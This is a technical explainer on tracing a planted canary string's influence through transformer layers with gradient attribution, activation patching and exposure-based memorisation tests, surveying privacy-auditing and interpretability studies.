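# Locating a planted token's influence in a transformer: layer-wise gradients and canary tests

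## What it means to locate a token's influence

In research on language models, a canary is a token or short string that appears nowhere else, so an experimenter who plants it in a model's input or training data can trace any effect it has back to the planting. Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, and experimenters often want to know which layers carry the canary's effect. Layer-wise gradient methods measure how strongly the model's output depends on what each layer computes or on its weights. Localisation is the resulting claim that an effect passes through, or sits in, a particular part of the network.

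There is no standard protocol for combining canaries with layer-wise gradients. Experimenters draw on research into attribution (which parts of an input or a network account for an output), the memorisation of training text, auditing models for privacy leaks, and planted triggers (strings that a model has been trained to respond to with a particular change in behaviour). Mechanistic interpretability, the wider study of what happens inside neural networks, also developed from several lines of research. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe research communities in language processing and computer vision that worked separately on related questions before converging, and they judge the field's standards to be "still evolving".

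### A prompt inside a transformer

In the prompt "The locker code is qivrat. The locker code is", "qivrat" is an invented identifier. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes. A common word usually becomes one token, while an unfamiliar string tends to become several. If "qivrat" is split into "qiv" and "rat", the prompt has eleven tokens, counting the full stop, with "qiv" at position 5, "rat" at position 6 and the final "is" at position 11. The model then assigns a probability to every possible twelfth token. If it copies the code from earlier in the prompt, most of the probability goes to "qiv".

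Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each position, to which every layer adds its output. Barez and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part adds its output. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. If we apply the formula at each layer from bottom to top, the final stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers added.

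Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The other part of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at position 11 into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

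This architecture limits where "qivrat" can act. Suppose the experimenter replaces it with "bexlo", another invented code that also makes two tokens. The embedding at position 11 stays the same, because the word there is still "is". Any difference between the two predictions must therefore reach position 11 through attention, in one or more layers. The blogger slavachalnev pictures the possible routes as a grid, with positions along the horizontal axis and layers up the vertical one. The vector at each point can influence only vectors in higher layers, at the same position or further right. Finding out which of these routes a given model uses requires measurement.

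### Gradients and the backward pass

A gradient is a rate of change. Suppose we raise one number in the residual stream, say the 200th entry of the vector at position 5 after layer 4, by 0.01, and the logit of "qiv" rises by 0.03. The rate is then about 3. The gradient at that position and layer lists this rate for every entry of the vector. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain the gradient at the embeddings as the sensitivity of a prediction to each input token. Gradients at later layers can be read the same way, as the sensitivity of the prediction to the vectors there.

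Measuring these rates by changing one number at a time would be slow. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each residual vector. An eleven-token prompt therefore produces about 101,000 numbers, even if we count only one vector per layer and position, and each number would need its own run.

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes all of the rates at once. It runs the model forward and records the intermediate values, then works backward from the output using the chain rule. It combines the rate for layer 12's vector with the rate at which that vector responds to layer 11's to get the rate for layer 11's vector, and so on down to the embeddings. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the example $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2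 - \sin x_2$. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$, one backward sweep yields both slopes, 5.5 and about 1.72. For a function with a single output, the calculation typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, however many inputs there are. It also needs a good deal of memory, because the intermediate values have to stay available until the sweep reaches them.

One backward pass can compute gradients for both weights and activations. Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the temporary values, including the residual stream, that the model computes afresh for each prompt. Training needs only the weight gradients, and Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that keeping the activation gradients as well is odd by ordinary standards. However, mapping the layers during a run requires them.

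### The output metric

The backward pass has to start from a single number, but a transformer produces tens of thousands of logits at each position, and differentiating all of them would take a separate pass for each. The experimenter must therefore first choose an output metric, the number whose change the gradients will be used to explain.

For the locker prompt, a sensible metric is the logit of "qiv" minus the logit of "bex", the first token of "bexlo". The string "bexlo" is a control canary that matches the planted one in length and form but was never planted itself. Subtracting the logit of "bex" removes whatever raises both tokens equally, such as a tendency to continue "The locker code is" with something that looks like a code, and leaves only what is specific to the identifier.

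In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this logit difference to the alternatives. Each component of the network adds something to the residual stream, and the logit difference is very nearly a linear function of the stream, so a component's addition has about the same effect whatever the others have contributed. Its effect on a token's probability, however, depends on where that probability started. With only two candidate tokens, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. A gradient of probability therefore shrinks towards zero in every layer once the model is nearly certain of "qiv", even if the identifier in the prompt is the whole reason for the certainty.

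The choice of output measure can change which tokens appear influential. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. The paper computed a ratio for how far the last token of the fact's subject stood out. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 when the output measure was probability and 1.22 when it was logit difference, even though the model, prompts and interventions were the same.

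Logit difference rises when the logit for "qiv" rises or the logit for "bex" falls, so an intervention that merely damages the model can look like one that restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits too.

### Influence in a run and storage in weights

The question of where "qivrat" acts can mean two things. In the prompt above, the identifier is an input canary, a canary placed in the prompt, and its influence passes through activations during one run of the model. "Where" then means the route this influence takes, and the tool for finding it is the activation gradient, the rate at which the output metric changes as an internal activation changes.

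We know in advance where the information starts and ends. Before the first layer, the "qivrat" and "bexlo" prompts differ only at positions 5 and 6. After the last layer, everything that matters to the prediction has to be at position 11. The experiment therefore tells us something new only about what happens between those points. Nanda gives an example from GPT-2 Small, using the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and a second version in which Mary gives the bag. Patching the residual stream layer by layer showed that the information about the giver stays at the position of the repeated name through the early layers, moves around layers 7 and 8, and then stays at the final token. Nanda warns that such a map shows where a piece of information flows, but not what the model computes with it along the way.

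In larger models, a small set of attention heads seems to do most of this fetching. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that these retrieval heads make up about 5% of all heads. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored every head in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and found the strong retrieval heads almost exclusively in the latter half of the layers. The influence of "qivrat" probably moves to position 11 in those layers too, though neither result comes from a canary experiment.

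If the first sentence of the prompt is deleted, only "The locker code is" remains, and an ordinary model is unlikely to continue with "qiv". But suppose the model does complete the sentence, because the experimenter put "The locker code is qivrat" into its training data many times. "Qivrat" is then a training canary. The prompt no longer contains it, so it must come from the weights, and "where" now means where it is stored. The tool for this case is the weight gradient, which is the rate at which the loss on a text changes as the model's weights change. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the text's actual tokens less probability.

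Research on stored facts suggests where such a completion might come from. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) describes experiments that corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, then restored internal states to see which ones brought the right answer back. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention had its larger effect at the prompt's last token. The paper hypothesises that middle-layer MLPs recall the fact. If a training canary behaves like a fact, then "qivrat" comes from middle-layer MLPs when the model has learned it and through late attention heads when the model reads it in the prompt, so the same identifier gives a different map of influence in each case. The details probably depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers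 Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, come closer to a direct comparison. They gave four small models the same 50 examples about invented words such as "brindlex", either in the prompt or through a few steps of training. When asked for a fact from the examples, the models were right every time with the examples in the prompt, but at most 5% of the time after 20 steps of training on them, with no examples in the prompt. On a task in which Qwen3-1.7B had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract, neurons associated with the comparison were more active when the examples were in the prompt, and neurons associated with the arithmetic were more active when the model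 had been trained on them. This result covers one task in one model, with activity read at the final prompt token in six chosen layers, and activity is weaker evidence than a causal test. Still, it fits the idea that the same information takes a different path through the network depending on whether it comes from the prompt or from training.

A map of a run's activations can also mislead about where an ability is stored. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component may look decisive in the activations because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even though its own weights hold little of the ability. They copied weights from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, one component at a time. The likely sources of the ability were shallow components, and attention heads in the middle layers collected and routed their signals.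 If the same were true of what a model had learned about "qivrat", a large activation gradient in the middle layers would correctly show where the signal passes but mislead about which weights store it.

Memorised information need not be stored in one place. Transformers usually have more capacity than a task needs, and Barez and colleagues note that many components can hold the same information, so even a component with a strong causal effect may be a small part of the mechanism. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found no single internal representation that encodes the whole of a longer memorised passage. Studies disagree even about the rough region involved. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) singles out an attention head in layer 1 of the small model GPT-Neo 125M that attends strongly to rare tokens, which may be relevant to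 canaries because they are rare by design. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts the evidence for early layers with another study, in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced verbatim recall, and attributes the conflict to different forms of memorisation.

Both carriers can act in a single run, when a model trained on the canary also receives it in the prompt. Their effects are not additive. When Niu and colleagues supplied the examples both in training and in the prompt, recall of facts from the prompt often got worse, and in Llama-3.2-1B it fell from 100% to 19% after 20 training steps. To isolate the path of an input canary's influence, an experimenter therefore needs a model that has never been trained on that string.

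## How canaries are designed and measured

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced canary tests of language models in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), taking the name from the canary in a coal mine. They wanted to know whether a model trained on private text might complete one person's sentence with another person's secret. In an early experiment, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small network on it. When they prompted the network with the sentence up to "078-", it filled in the remaining digits. The network was recurrent, an older design than the transformer, but the method applies to transformers too because it needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to text.

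But exact completion is a crude test, because a model may have learned a good deal about the number and still rank a wrong digit highest. To find the layers behind an effect, an experimenter also needs to know whether the effect exists and how large it is. The paper's graded measure, exposure, is still used for this.

### Exposure

The obvious measure would be the probability that the model gives to the canary, but this depends mostly on how natural the string is. As Carlini and colleagues point out, any decent model of English will prefer "Mary had a little lamb" to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. They therefore compare a canary only with the strings that might have been planted in its place. They fix a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, draw the digits at random and plant the result. After training, they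 rank all the possible numbers by the probability that the model gives to each complete sentence. If $N$ is the number of possible secrets and $c$ is the canary, then

$$\mathrm{exposure}(c) = \log_2 N - \log_2 \mathrm{rank}(c)$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 29.9 bits. One that ranks thousandth has 19.9. A canary in the middle of the list, which would be its average position if the model had learned nothing, has an exposure of 1 bit.

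Someone guessing the number without the model would need about $N/2$ attempts on average. With the model, they could try the numbers from most to least probable and reach the canary after exactly $\mathrm{rank}(c)$ attempts. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of attempts needed with the model.

In one run the planted number was 281265017, and it ranked first. The runner-up, 281265117, differs by one digit and had about a fifteenth of the planted number's probability. But the model's most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so generation that always took the most likely next digit would not have produced the canary. A careful test therefore reports both the canary's exposure and whether the model actually reproduces it.

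The numbers that nobody planted serve as control canaries. Scoring all of them is rarely practical, but exposure is also $-\log_2$ of the fraction of possible strings that are at least as likely as the canary under the model, which a random sample can estimate. If the canary is more likely than all of 1,000 sampled controls, the sample shows only that exposure is probably around 10 bits or more. To estimate higher exposures, Carlini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the controls' scores and extrapolated. They then checked the estimates by trying to extract canaries from models, searching about $2^{30}$ possible secrets. The search always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

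### Choosing the string

Exposure is only meaningful if the experimenter drew the canary at random. There are $26^6$, or about 309 million, strings of six lowercase letters, so if "qivrat" was drawn at random from them, its maximum exposure is 28.2 bits. If someone made it up as a plausible-looking code, the calculation no longer holds. People prefer pronounceable strings, and language models assign those strings higher probability, so "qivrat" would outrank most of the 309 million before any training on it. Carlini and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the choice of the random part and little on the fixed part of the format.

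A canary's length limits how many random bits it can hold. Each random digit adds 3.3 bits, and eight words drawn from a vocabulary of 267,735 can hold 144. Longer canaries are also easier to detect, but they complicate a layer experiment. Once a model has produced "qiv", it can predict "rat" from the token just before it, but it has to predict "qiv" from the wording of the prompt or an earlier mention. The two predictions may well depend on different layers. A single-token secret avoids this problem but gives a weaker signal.

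Rarity strongly affects that signal. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on a set of conversations with added canaries, each made of ordinary text followed by a secret, usually one token long. They then used only the loss to guess which canaries had been in the training data. They measured the share of planted canaries they could detect while wrongly flagging 1% of those they had left out.

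In GPT-2 Small, the test detected 4.4% of the canaries when the secret was a random token and 11.4% when it was one of the rarest tokens in the training data. Using a pair of tokens that seldom follow each other raised detection to 20.2%. Detection was highest, at 42.4%, with tokens newly added to the vocabulary, which the model could not have been trained on before. With eight secret tokens instead of one, detection rose to 24.8% for random tokens and 38.6% for rare ones.

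The ranking of canary types varied between models. In Llama-3.2-1B, new tokens did worst, at 28.2%, compared with 44.2% for random tokens and 52.4% for unlikely pairs. A higher learning rate raised the result for new tokens to 54.6%, so the ranking partly reflects the training settings.

New tokens have another drawback for studying layers. Panda and colleagues attribute the strength of new tokens as canaries to the model's vocabulary table, which has one row of numbers per token. Training changes a row substantially only when its token appears, so a new token's row stays almost untouched until the model trains on the canary. If much of what the model learns about the canary goes into that row, much of the effect lies at the ends of the network, outside the layers the experimenter wants to compare. A rare but existing token is probably better for localisation, even where it is harder to detect.

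A model only has to detect an input canary, not learn it, so more kinds of text can serve as one. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) hid canaries among the worked examples that a prompt gives a model before its task. They inserted the canary in a random half of the runs, then asked a question designed to reveal whether it was there. They compared random hexadecimal characters (the digits 0–9 and letters a–f), a series of rare tokens, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". On a text-classification task, with 100 trials per combination, the hexadecimal strings were the most reliable across Qwen2.5, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, except that they did poorly on Llama under one of the two best ways of asking.

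These types of canary would also test different things in a layer experiment. A random hexadecimal string has no meaning, so the model can do little with it except match or copy it. A false statement conflicts with what the model learned in training, so its influence would pass through the layers that retrieve the true fact as well as those that process the prompt. That may be more interesting to study, but the layer-wise results would be harder to interpret.

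### Dose, placement and interference

The experimenter also decides how many times the model will see a training canary. This number, the dose, means little without the size of the training set. Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, was trained on billions of word sequences. When Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in its training data, exposure reached only 10 after 10,000 insertions. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, four insertions were enough for complete memorisation.

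In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in current models at OpenAI. Their text canaries were training examples with a random four-digit code in the reply, so they could rank each code against all 10,000 possibilities, and the maximum exposure was 13.3. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite emails, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 4. Canaries that appeared 16 times reached the maximum, and the model often reproduced their codes exactly.

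The same number of repetitions can produce very different exposure depending on when in training they occur. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' questions, and included each canary eight times, all within the first, middle or last fifth of the run. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7 for early canaries, 8.7 for middle ones and 13.3 for late ones. This fits Carlini and colleagues' measurements throughout training, in which exposure jumped each time the model was trained on the canary and tended to drift down in between.

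However, most training runs lower the learning rate as they go. When Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with a common schedule called cosine decay, the figures were 8.8, 8.2 and 1.3. The late canaries went from completely memorised to barely detectable, presumably because the updates were by then too small to store them. The spacing between repeats also mattered. In a vision-language model that saw each canary twice, exposure was higher when the two appearances were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart.

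Experimenters usually plant many canaries in one run, because training a separate model for each would cost too much. The canaries can then affect one another. In the GPT-OSS-20B data, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum of 13.3 when mixed with canaries that appeared more or fewer times.

The total number of canary examples also differed between those two designs, but a more controlled test in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a similar result. The team kept one group of canaries fixed, including their positions in the data, and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. Median exposure for canaries seen only once rose from 4.1 to 7.0. The frequent canaries may make the rare ones easier to learn by teaching the model the format they all share, though the paper does not settle the cause.

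Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, studied the opposite problem, in which canaries make one another harder to detect. If two canaries are similar, training on one makes the model do better on both, so it is harder to tell whether the second was in the data. To measure this interference, they take the gap between a canary's score when the model has trained on it and its score when the model has not, and calculate how much that gap varies over random selections of the other canaries. Without interference, the gap would be the same whichever other canaries were present.

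Linear regression shows what determines the size of the effect. Suppose that $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs of two canaries. Adding the first canary to the training data changes the loss on the second by

$$\gamma\, x_1^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_2$$

where $\gamma$ is a number that depends on the two canaries and the original fit. The change is zero when the two inputs are orthogonal, once the training data have set the scale. Dagréou and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks by adjusting 1,000 canaries until the network's internal representations of them were close to orthogonal. Interference fell by about a factor of ten. The share of canaries that they could detect, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, rose from 11% to 31%. They worked with image classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to text, but the advice to make canaries dissimilar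 probably does.

Interference matters more for locating a canary than for detecting it. If an experimenter plants fifty codes in the same sentence, some of the change in the weights will come from learning the sentence rather than any particular code. A map of the layers that changed would then show where the model learned the format. Control canaries in the same format, left out of training, help to separate learning the format from learning the code.

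### Secrets that the context gives away

*Unmasking the Secret Code* compares training with and without the code in the input. Each training example consisted of an input and a reply, and only errors in the reply affected the weights. The reply always contained the code. In one condition the input contained it too, and in the other the input had "[redacted]" in its place. After training, the team hid the code from the input in both conditions and measured exposure.

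In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries with redacted inputs reached the maximum exposure by 16 appearances. Canaries with visible codes still had an exposure below 1.2 after 64 appearances, close to the value for a string the model had never seen. The model had produced these codes correctly throughout training because it had learned to copy them from the input. When the team put a different code into the input, the model copied the new one every time.

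Between these extremes were inputs that contained the code in encoded form. One version added each digit to the preceding digit, kept only the last digit of the sum, and replaced it with the name of a fruit. The input still determined the answer, but the model had to decode it. Exposure was generally between the levels in the visible and redacted conditions. The model seems to store a secret more when the secret is harder to work out from the context.

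Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on examples in which the input mentions the locker code "qivrat" and the reply repeats it. The model will soon complete the reply perfectly. Gradients computed with "qivrat" still in the input will then map how the model copies the code, probably mostly through late retrieval heads. They don't show where the model stored the code, and it may have stored almost nothing. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing each canary with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, which separates copying from recall before anyone looks inside the network.

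### Three scores for the same canary

Even with a well-designed canary, the verdict on memorization can depend on which tokens the experimenter scores. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on sets of 20 canaries. In the text set, each reply consisted of ten tokens of fixed wording, a label, a secret of 16 hexadecimal characters, and an ending, in that order. They then trained the model further on unrelated data and tested whether its memory of the canaries had changed.

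The canary tests used three measures. The first was the average loss over the first 20 tokens of the reply, which covered the fixed wording and 9 of the secret's 13 tokens. The second was the average loss over the whole secret, and the third was the share of canaries that the model reproduced exactly. A rise in loss suggests forgetting. The measures gave conflicting results in the cases below.

| Further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, whole secret | Exact recall |
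|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items on a screen | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100% → 88% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% → 100% |
| Finding items on a screen, after brief canary training | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% → 0% |

In the first case, the model had begun to get the secret's last token wrong for a few canaries, but the 20-token window ended before that token. In the second, the loss over the window changed, but about 99% of the change came from the fixed wording, and the secret was intact. The third case used canaries tied to screenshots, which the model had only partly learned. The fall in loss over the first 20 tokens looks like returning memory, but the loss on the whole secret suggests the opposite. Fan and colleagues do not decide whether memory returned, because the model might only have become better at predicting hexadecimal characters in general. Decoys, the paper's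 name for control canaries, could distinguish between the two explanations.

These are small effects in one model, and the team picked the cases after seeing the results, so they show that such disagreements can happen but not how often. The choice of score still matters for layer-wise gradients, because a backward pass has to start from one of these scores. If it started from the 20-token loss, the gradient at each layer would mix how the model handles the fixed wording with how it handles the secret, and would leave out the secret's last four tokens. The output metric should cover the whole secret and nothing else, and the experimenter should compute the same metric for decoys.

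### Planted texts in the Hubble models

Canaries can be ordinary-looking text as well as meaningless strings. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted such text in the pretraining data of a family of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The main models come in pairs, with a standard model trained on a cleaned web corpus and a "perturbed" one trained on the same corpus with the planted texts added. The planted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, court cases, invented biographies, chat logs with random usernames, and questions from benchmark tests.

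The team randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. The texts that appeared 0 times are the controls. To keep the counts accurate, the team first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts. They then inserted each copy between two existing documents, so that it appeared in the training data like any other document. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

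The results agree with the fine-tuning studies on dose and timing, at a much larger scale. The same number of copies had a weaker effect on the model trained on 500 billion tokens than on the one trained on 100 billion. The final model did not retain texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, and it retained more when the team inserted them only in the last quarter than when they spread them throughout. Here too, the number of copies needed to detect an effect depended on the measure. For Wikipedia passages, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model showed a significant effect at 4 copies, but a test of verbatim recall showed no effect until 16 copies.

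Wei and colleagues found less evidence of interference than the canary studies above did. They trained three smaller models, each with planted texts for only one type of risk (copyright, privacy or test contamination), and these behaved like the model that had all three. The findings need not conflict, because the Hubble comparison uses averages across very different kinds of text, while the canaries in *Unmasking the Secret Code* all shared one template.

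The biographies are written in natural text, and each gives nine details about a person, such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on it could nearly always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained most of the others, but it did much worse when given only the name. Its accuracy also varied with the kind of detail. The answer to where the model stores a biography may therefore depend on the detail and the prompt.

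### Canaries in a layer test

A naturally occurring sentence may have a large gradient at layer 12 for many reasons. It may be common in the training data, easy to predict, or similar to another sentence that is. Planting a canary removes this uncertainty if the experimenter draws it at random from a set of equally suitable strings, because then only the planting systematically distinguishes it from the rest.

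An experimenter can apply the logic of exposure to a single layer by ranking "qivrat" and 99 control canaries from the same draw by the size of their gradients at, say, layer 12. If training on "qivrat" made no difference there, "qivrat" would still rank first one time in a hundred. In a model with 24 layers, it would rank first in at least one layer about a fifth of the time by chance, if the layers were independent. A convincing result therefore needs more controls, or several planted canaries that point to the same layer. The controls must also split into the same number of tokens as the canary, or their gradients will differ for that reason alone. Studies of planted triggers similarly use fake and scrambled triggers as controls.

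An experimenter who plants a canary knows the cause of the effect but not which layer it is located in, unless they also train the canary into weights they choose.

The main objection to canaries is that a model may process a rare string differently from ordinary text. We would then learn little from the map for "qivrat" about how the model handles a name or a fact. The rare-token attention head in GPT-Neo 125M is one reason for this worry. Panda and colleagues also found that their privacy tests gave stronger results when random tokens preceded the secret than when natural text did. They attribute this to the likely continuations of natural text, which compete with the secret and which random tokens lack. A model may well use its layers differently when it has to overcome such competition.

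Carlini and colleagues checked whether models also memorise secrets that nobody planted. They trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained real credit card and social security numbers, and could extract three of the ten secrets they tested. This shows that models can memorise such secrets, but not that they store them in the same layers as canaries. Schwarzschild and colleagues also caution that their memorisation rates do not measure the risk for natural private records.

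Experimenters can reduce the problem by planting fluent text that is still chosen at random. For some of the Hubble data, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and planted a randomly chosen sentence from each pair. The other sentence is then a close control, and neither contains a strange token. Because the two sentences mean the same thing, a difference between their layer maps would reflect memory of the wording. To study memory of a fact, an experimenter would need to vary the fact instead, for example by giving an invented person a randomly chosen birthplace.

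## Gradients of activations: following a canary through the layers

An input canary does not change the model's weights, so an experimenter has to follow it through the activations of a single run. The locker prompt and its control canary, "bexlo", illustrate how this works.

### Two runs and a backward pass

The experimenter runs the model on "The locker code is qivrat. The locker code is" and stores the residual vector at every layer and position, then repeats this with "bexlo" in place of "qivrat". Both strings are two tokens long, so each vector in one run has a counterpart at the same layer and position in the other.

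The output metric $M$ is again the logit difference between "qiv" and "bex" at position 11. If the model copies whichever code it has read, $M$ might be 5 in the canary run and −5 in the control run, which leaves a difference of 10 to explain. This metric covers only the first token of the code, so tracing "rat" requires a longer prompt and another backward pass.

A backward pass from $M$ through one of the two runs gives the activation gradients. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, with $\ell = 0$ for the embeddings, then the gradient there is

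$$g_{\ell,t} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

GPT-2 Small has 13 depths at which to read this gradient (the embeddings and the outputs of 12 layers), so an eleven-token prompt gives a map of 143 cells. The architecture rules out many of these cells. Positions 1 to 4 come before the canary and cannot attend to it, so their vectors are identical in both runs. Only positions 5 and 6 matter at the embeddings, and only position 11 matters after layer 12. That leaves 80 cells where the canary's influence could show up.

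### Turning a gradient into a score

The gradient in each cell is a vector, but a map needs one number per cell. The simplest choice is the vector's length, the gradient norm $\|g_{\ell,t}\|_2$. It measures how much a very small nudge of fixed size in the most effective direction could change $M$.

Gradient times activation, $g_{\ell,t} \cdot h_{\ell,t}$, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the residual vector and adds up the products. It takes account of what the model holds in that cell, but not of what the cell would hold without the canary. Attribution patching uses the difference between the two runs instead:

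$$A_{\ell,t} = g_{\ell,t} \cdot \left(h^{\text{canary}}_{\ell,t} - h^{\text{control}}_{\ell,t}\right)$$

These scores can differ even in sign. Suppose that residual vectors had only two entries, and that in some cell the gradient is (3, −1), the canary run's vector is (0.4, 2.0) and the control run's is (0.1, 2.0). The gradient norm is about 3.2, gradient times activation is −0.8, and attribution patching gives 0.9. Gradient times activation is negative only because it includes the second entry, which is large but the same in both runs and so carries no information about which code was in the prompt.

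Layer normalisation causes a stranger error at the end of the network. Just before the logits, it rescales the residual vector to a standard length, so changing the vector's length doesn't affect the output. Nanda points out that the gradient of this step is therefore zero along the vector's own direction. So gradient times activation is about zero at position 11 after the last layer, even though the prediction depends entirely on that vector.

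Earlier work on layers also used gradient times activation. Saliency methods began with image classifiers, where the gradient of a class score marks influential pixels. The middle layers of those networks keep the picture's layout, but transformer layers mix information from across the text, so after six layers the vector at the position of "code" no longer describes only that word. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) deals with this by computing gradient times activation at a chosen layer, then using the model's own word-prediction output to translate the scores back into input tokens.

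The test on RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, involved hiding all the words of a text and revealing the highest-scoring ones first. On film reviews, scores from layer 7 gave the best results, with an average accuracy of 0.867 over the test, compared with 0.797 for scores from the embeddings and 0.748 for a random order. On news topics, layer 6 did best. These results identify the layers whose scores are best at picking out useful words, but they don't establish that the model's answer is determined in those layers.

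A canary makes the translation step unnecessary, because any difference between the two locker runs at position 9 must come from the identifier, no matter how much the layers have mixed information from different tokens.

The gradient norm is the basis of a recent method for scoring input tokens. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of token $t$ as

$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \left\| v^\top J_t \right\|_2$$

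where $J_t$ is the matrix of rates at which the model's final vector changes with the token's embedding, and $v$ is a direction in the space of final vectors. The choice of $v$ determines what the score explains. Semantic Scope takes the output vector of a particular token, which makes the score the gradient norm of that token's logit. Fisher Scope takes the direction in which a small change would alter the whole distribution of predictions most. Temperature Scope takes the direction of the final vector itself, because the length of that vector controls how confident the prediction is. For the locker prompt, the natural $v$ would be the output vector of "qiv" minus that of "bex".

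Liu and colleagues tested these scores on six models by blanking out the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. In Llama-3.2 1B, on passages whose last word depends on distant context, Semantic Scope scored −1.30 (more negative is better), compared with −0.26 for random tokens and −1.10 for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline input. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, Semantic Scope did slightly worse than the gradient multiplied by the embedding. Overall, the gradient norm is a reasonable guide to which tokens matter. But Jacobian Scopes measures gradients only at the embeddings, so it could show that "qivrat" affects the prediction, but not which layers carry the effect.

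### The intervention behind the estimate

Attribution patching estimates what activation patching would measure. If the experimenter inserts one activation from the canary run into the control run and lets the model recompute everything that depends on it, the effect is

$$P_{\ell,t} = M\left(\text{control run with } h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{canary}}_{\ell,t}\right) - M(\text{control run})$$

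Attribution patching estimates this effect by multiplying the slope of $M$ with respect to the activation, measured in the control run, by the change in the activation. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which would be exact if $M$ were linear in the replaced activation.

The experiment can also be reversed, so that activations from the control run replace those of the canary run. The gradient must then come from the canary run, because the estimate starts from the run that receives the patch. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this version in its definitions, and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes both.

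Inserting an activation into the control run tests whether it is sufficient for the effect, while removing it from the canary run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that two attention heads both copy "qiv" to position 11 and that either would be enough. Inserting one head's output into the control run raises $M$ considerably, but removing it from the canary run barely changes $M$, so that output is sufficient but not necessary. Estimating both directions takes only one more backward pass than estimating one. If the two estimates differ greatly, the heads may be redundant, or the response may be too nonlinear for a gradient to approximate.

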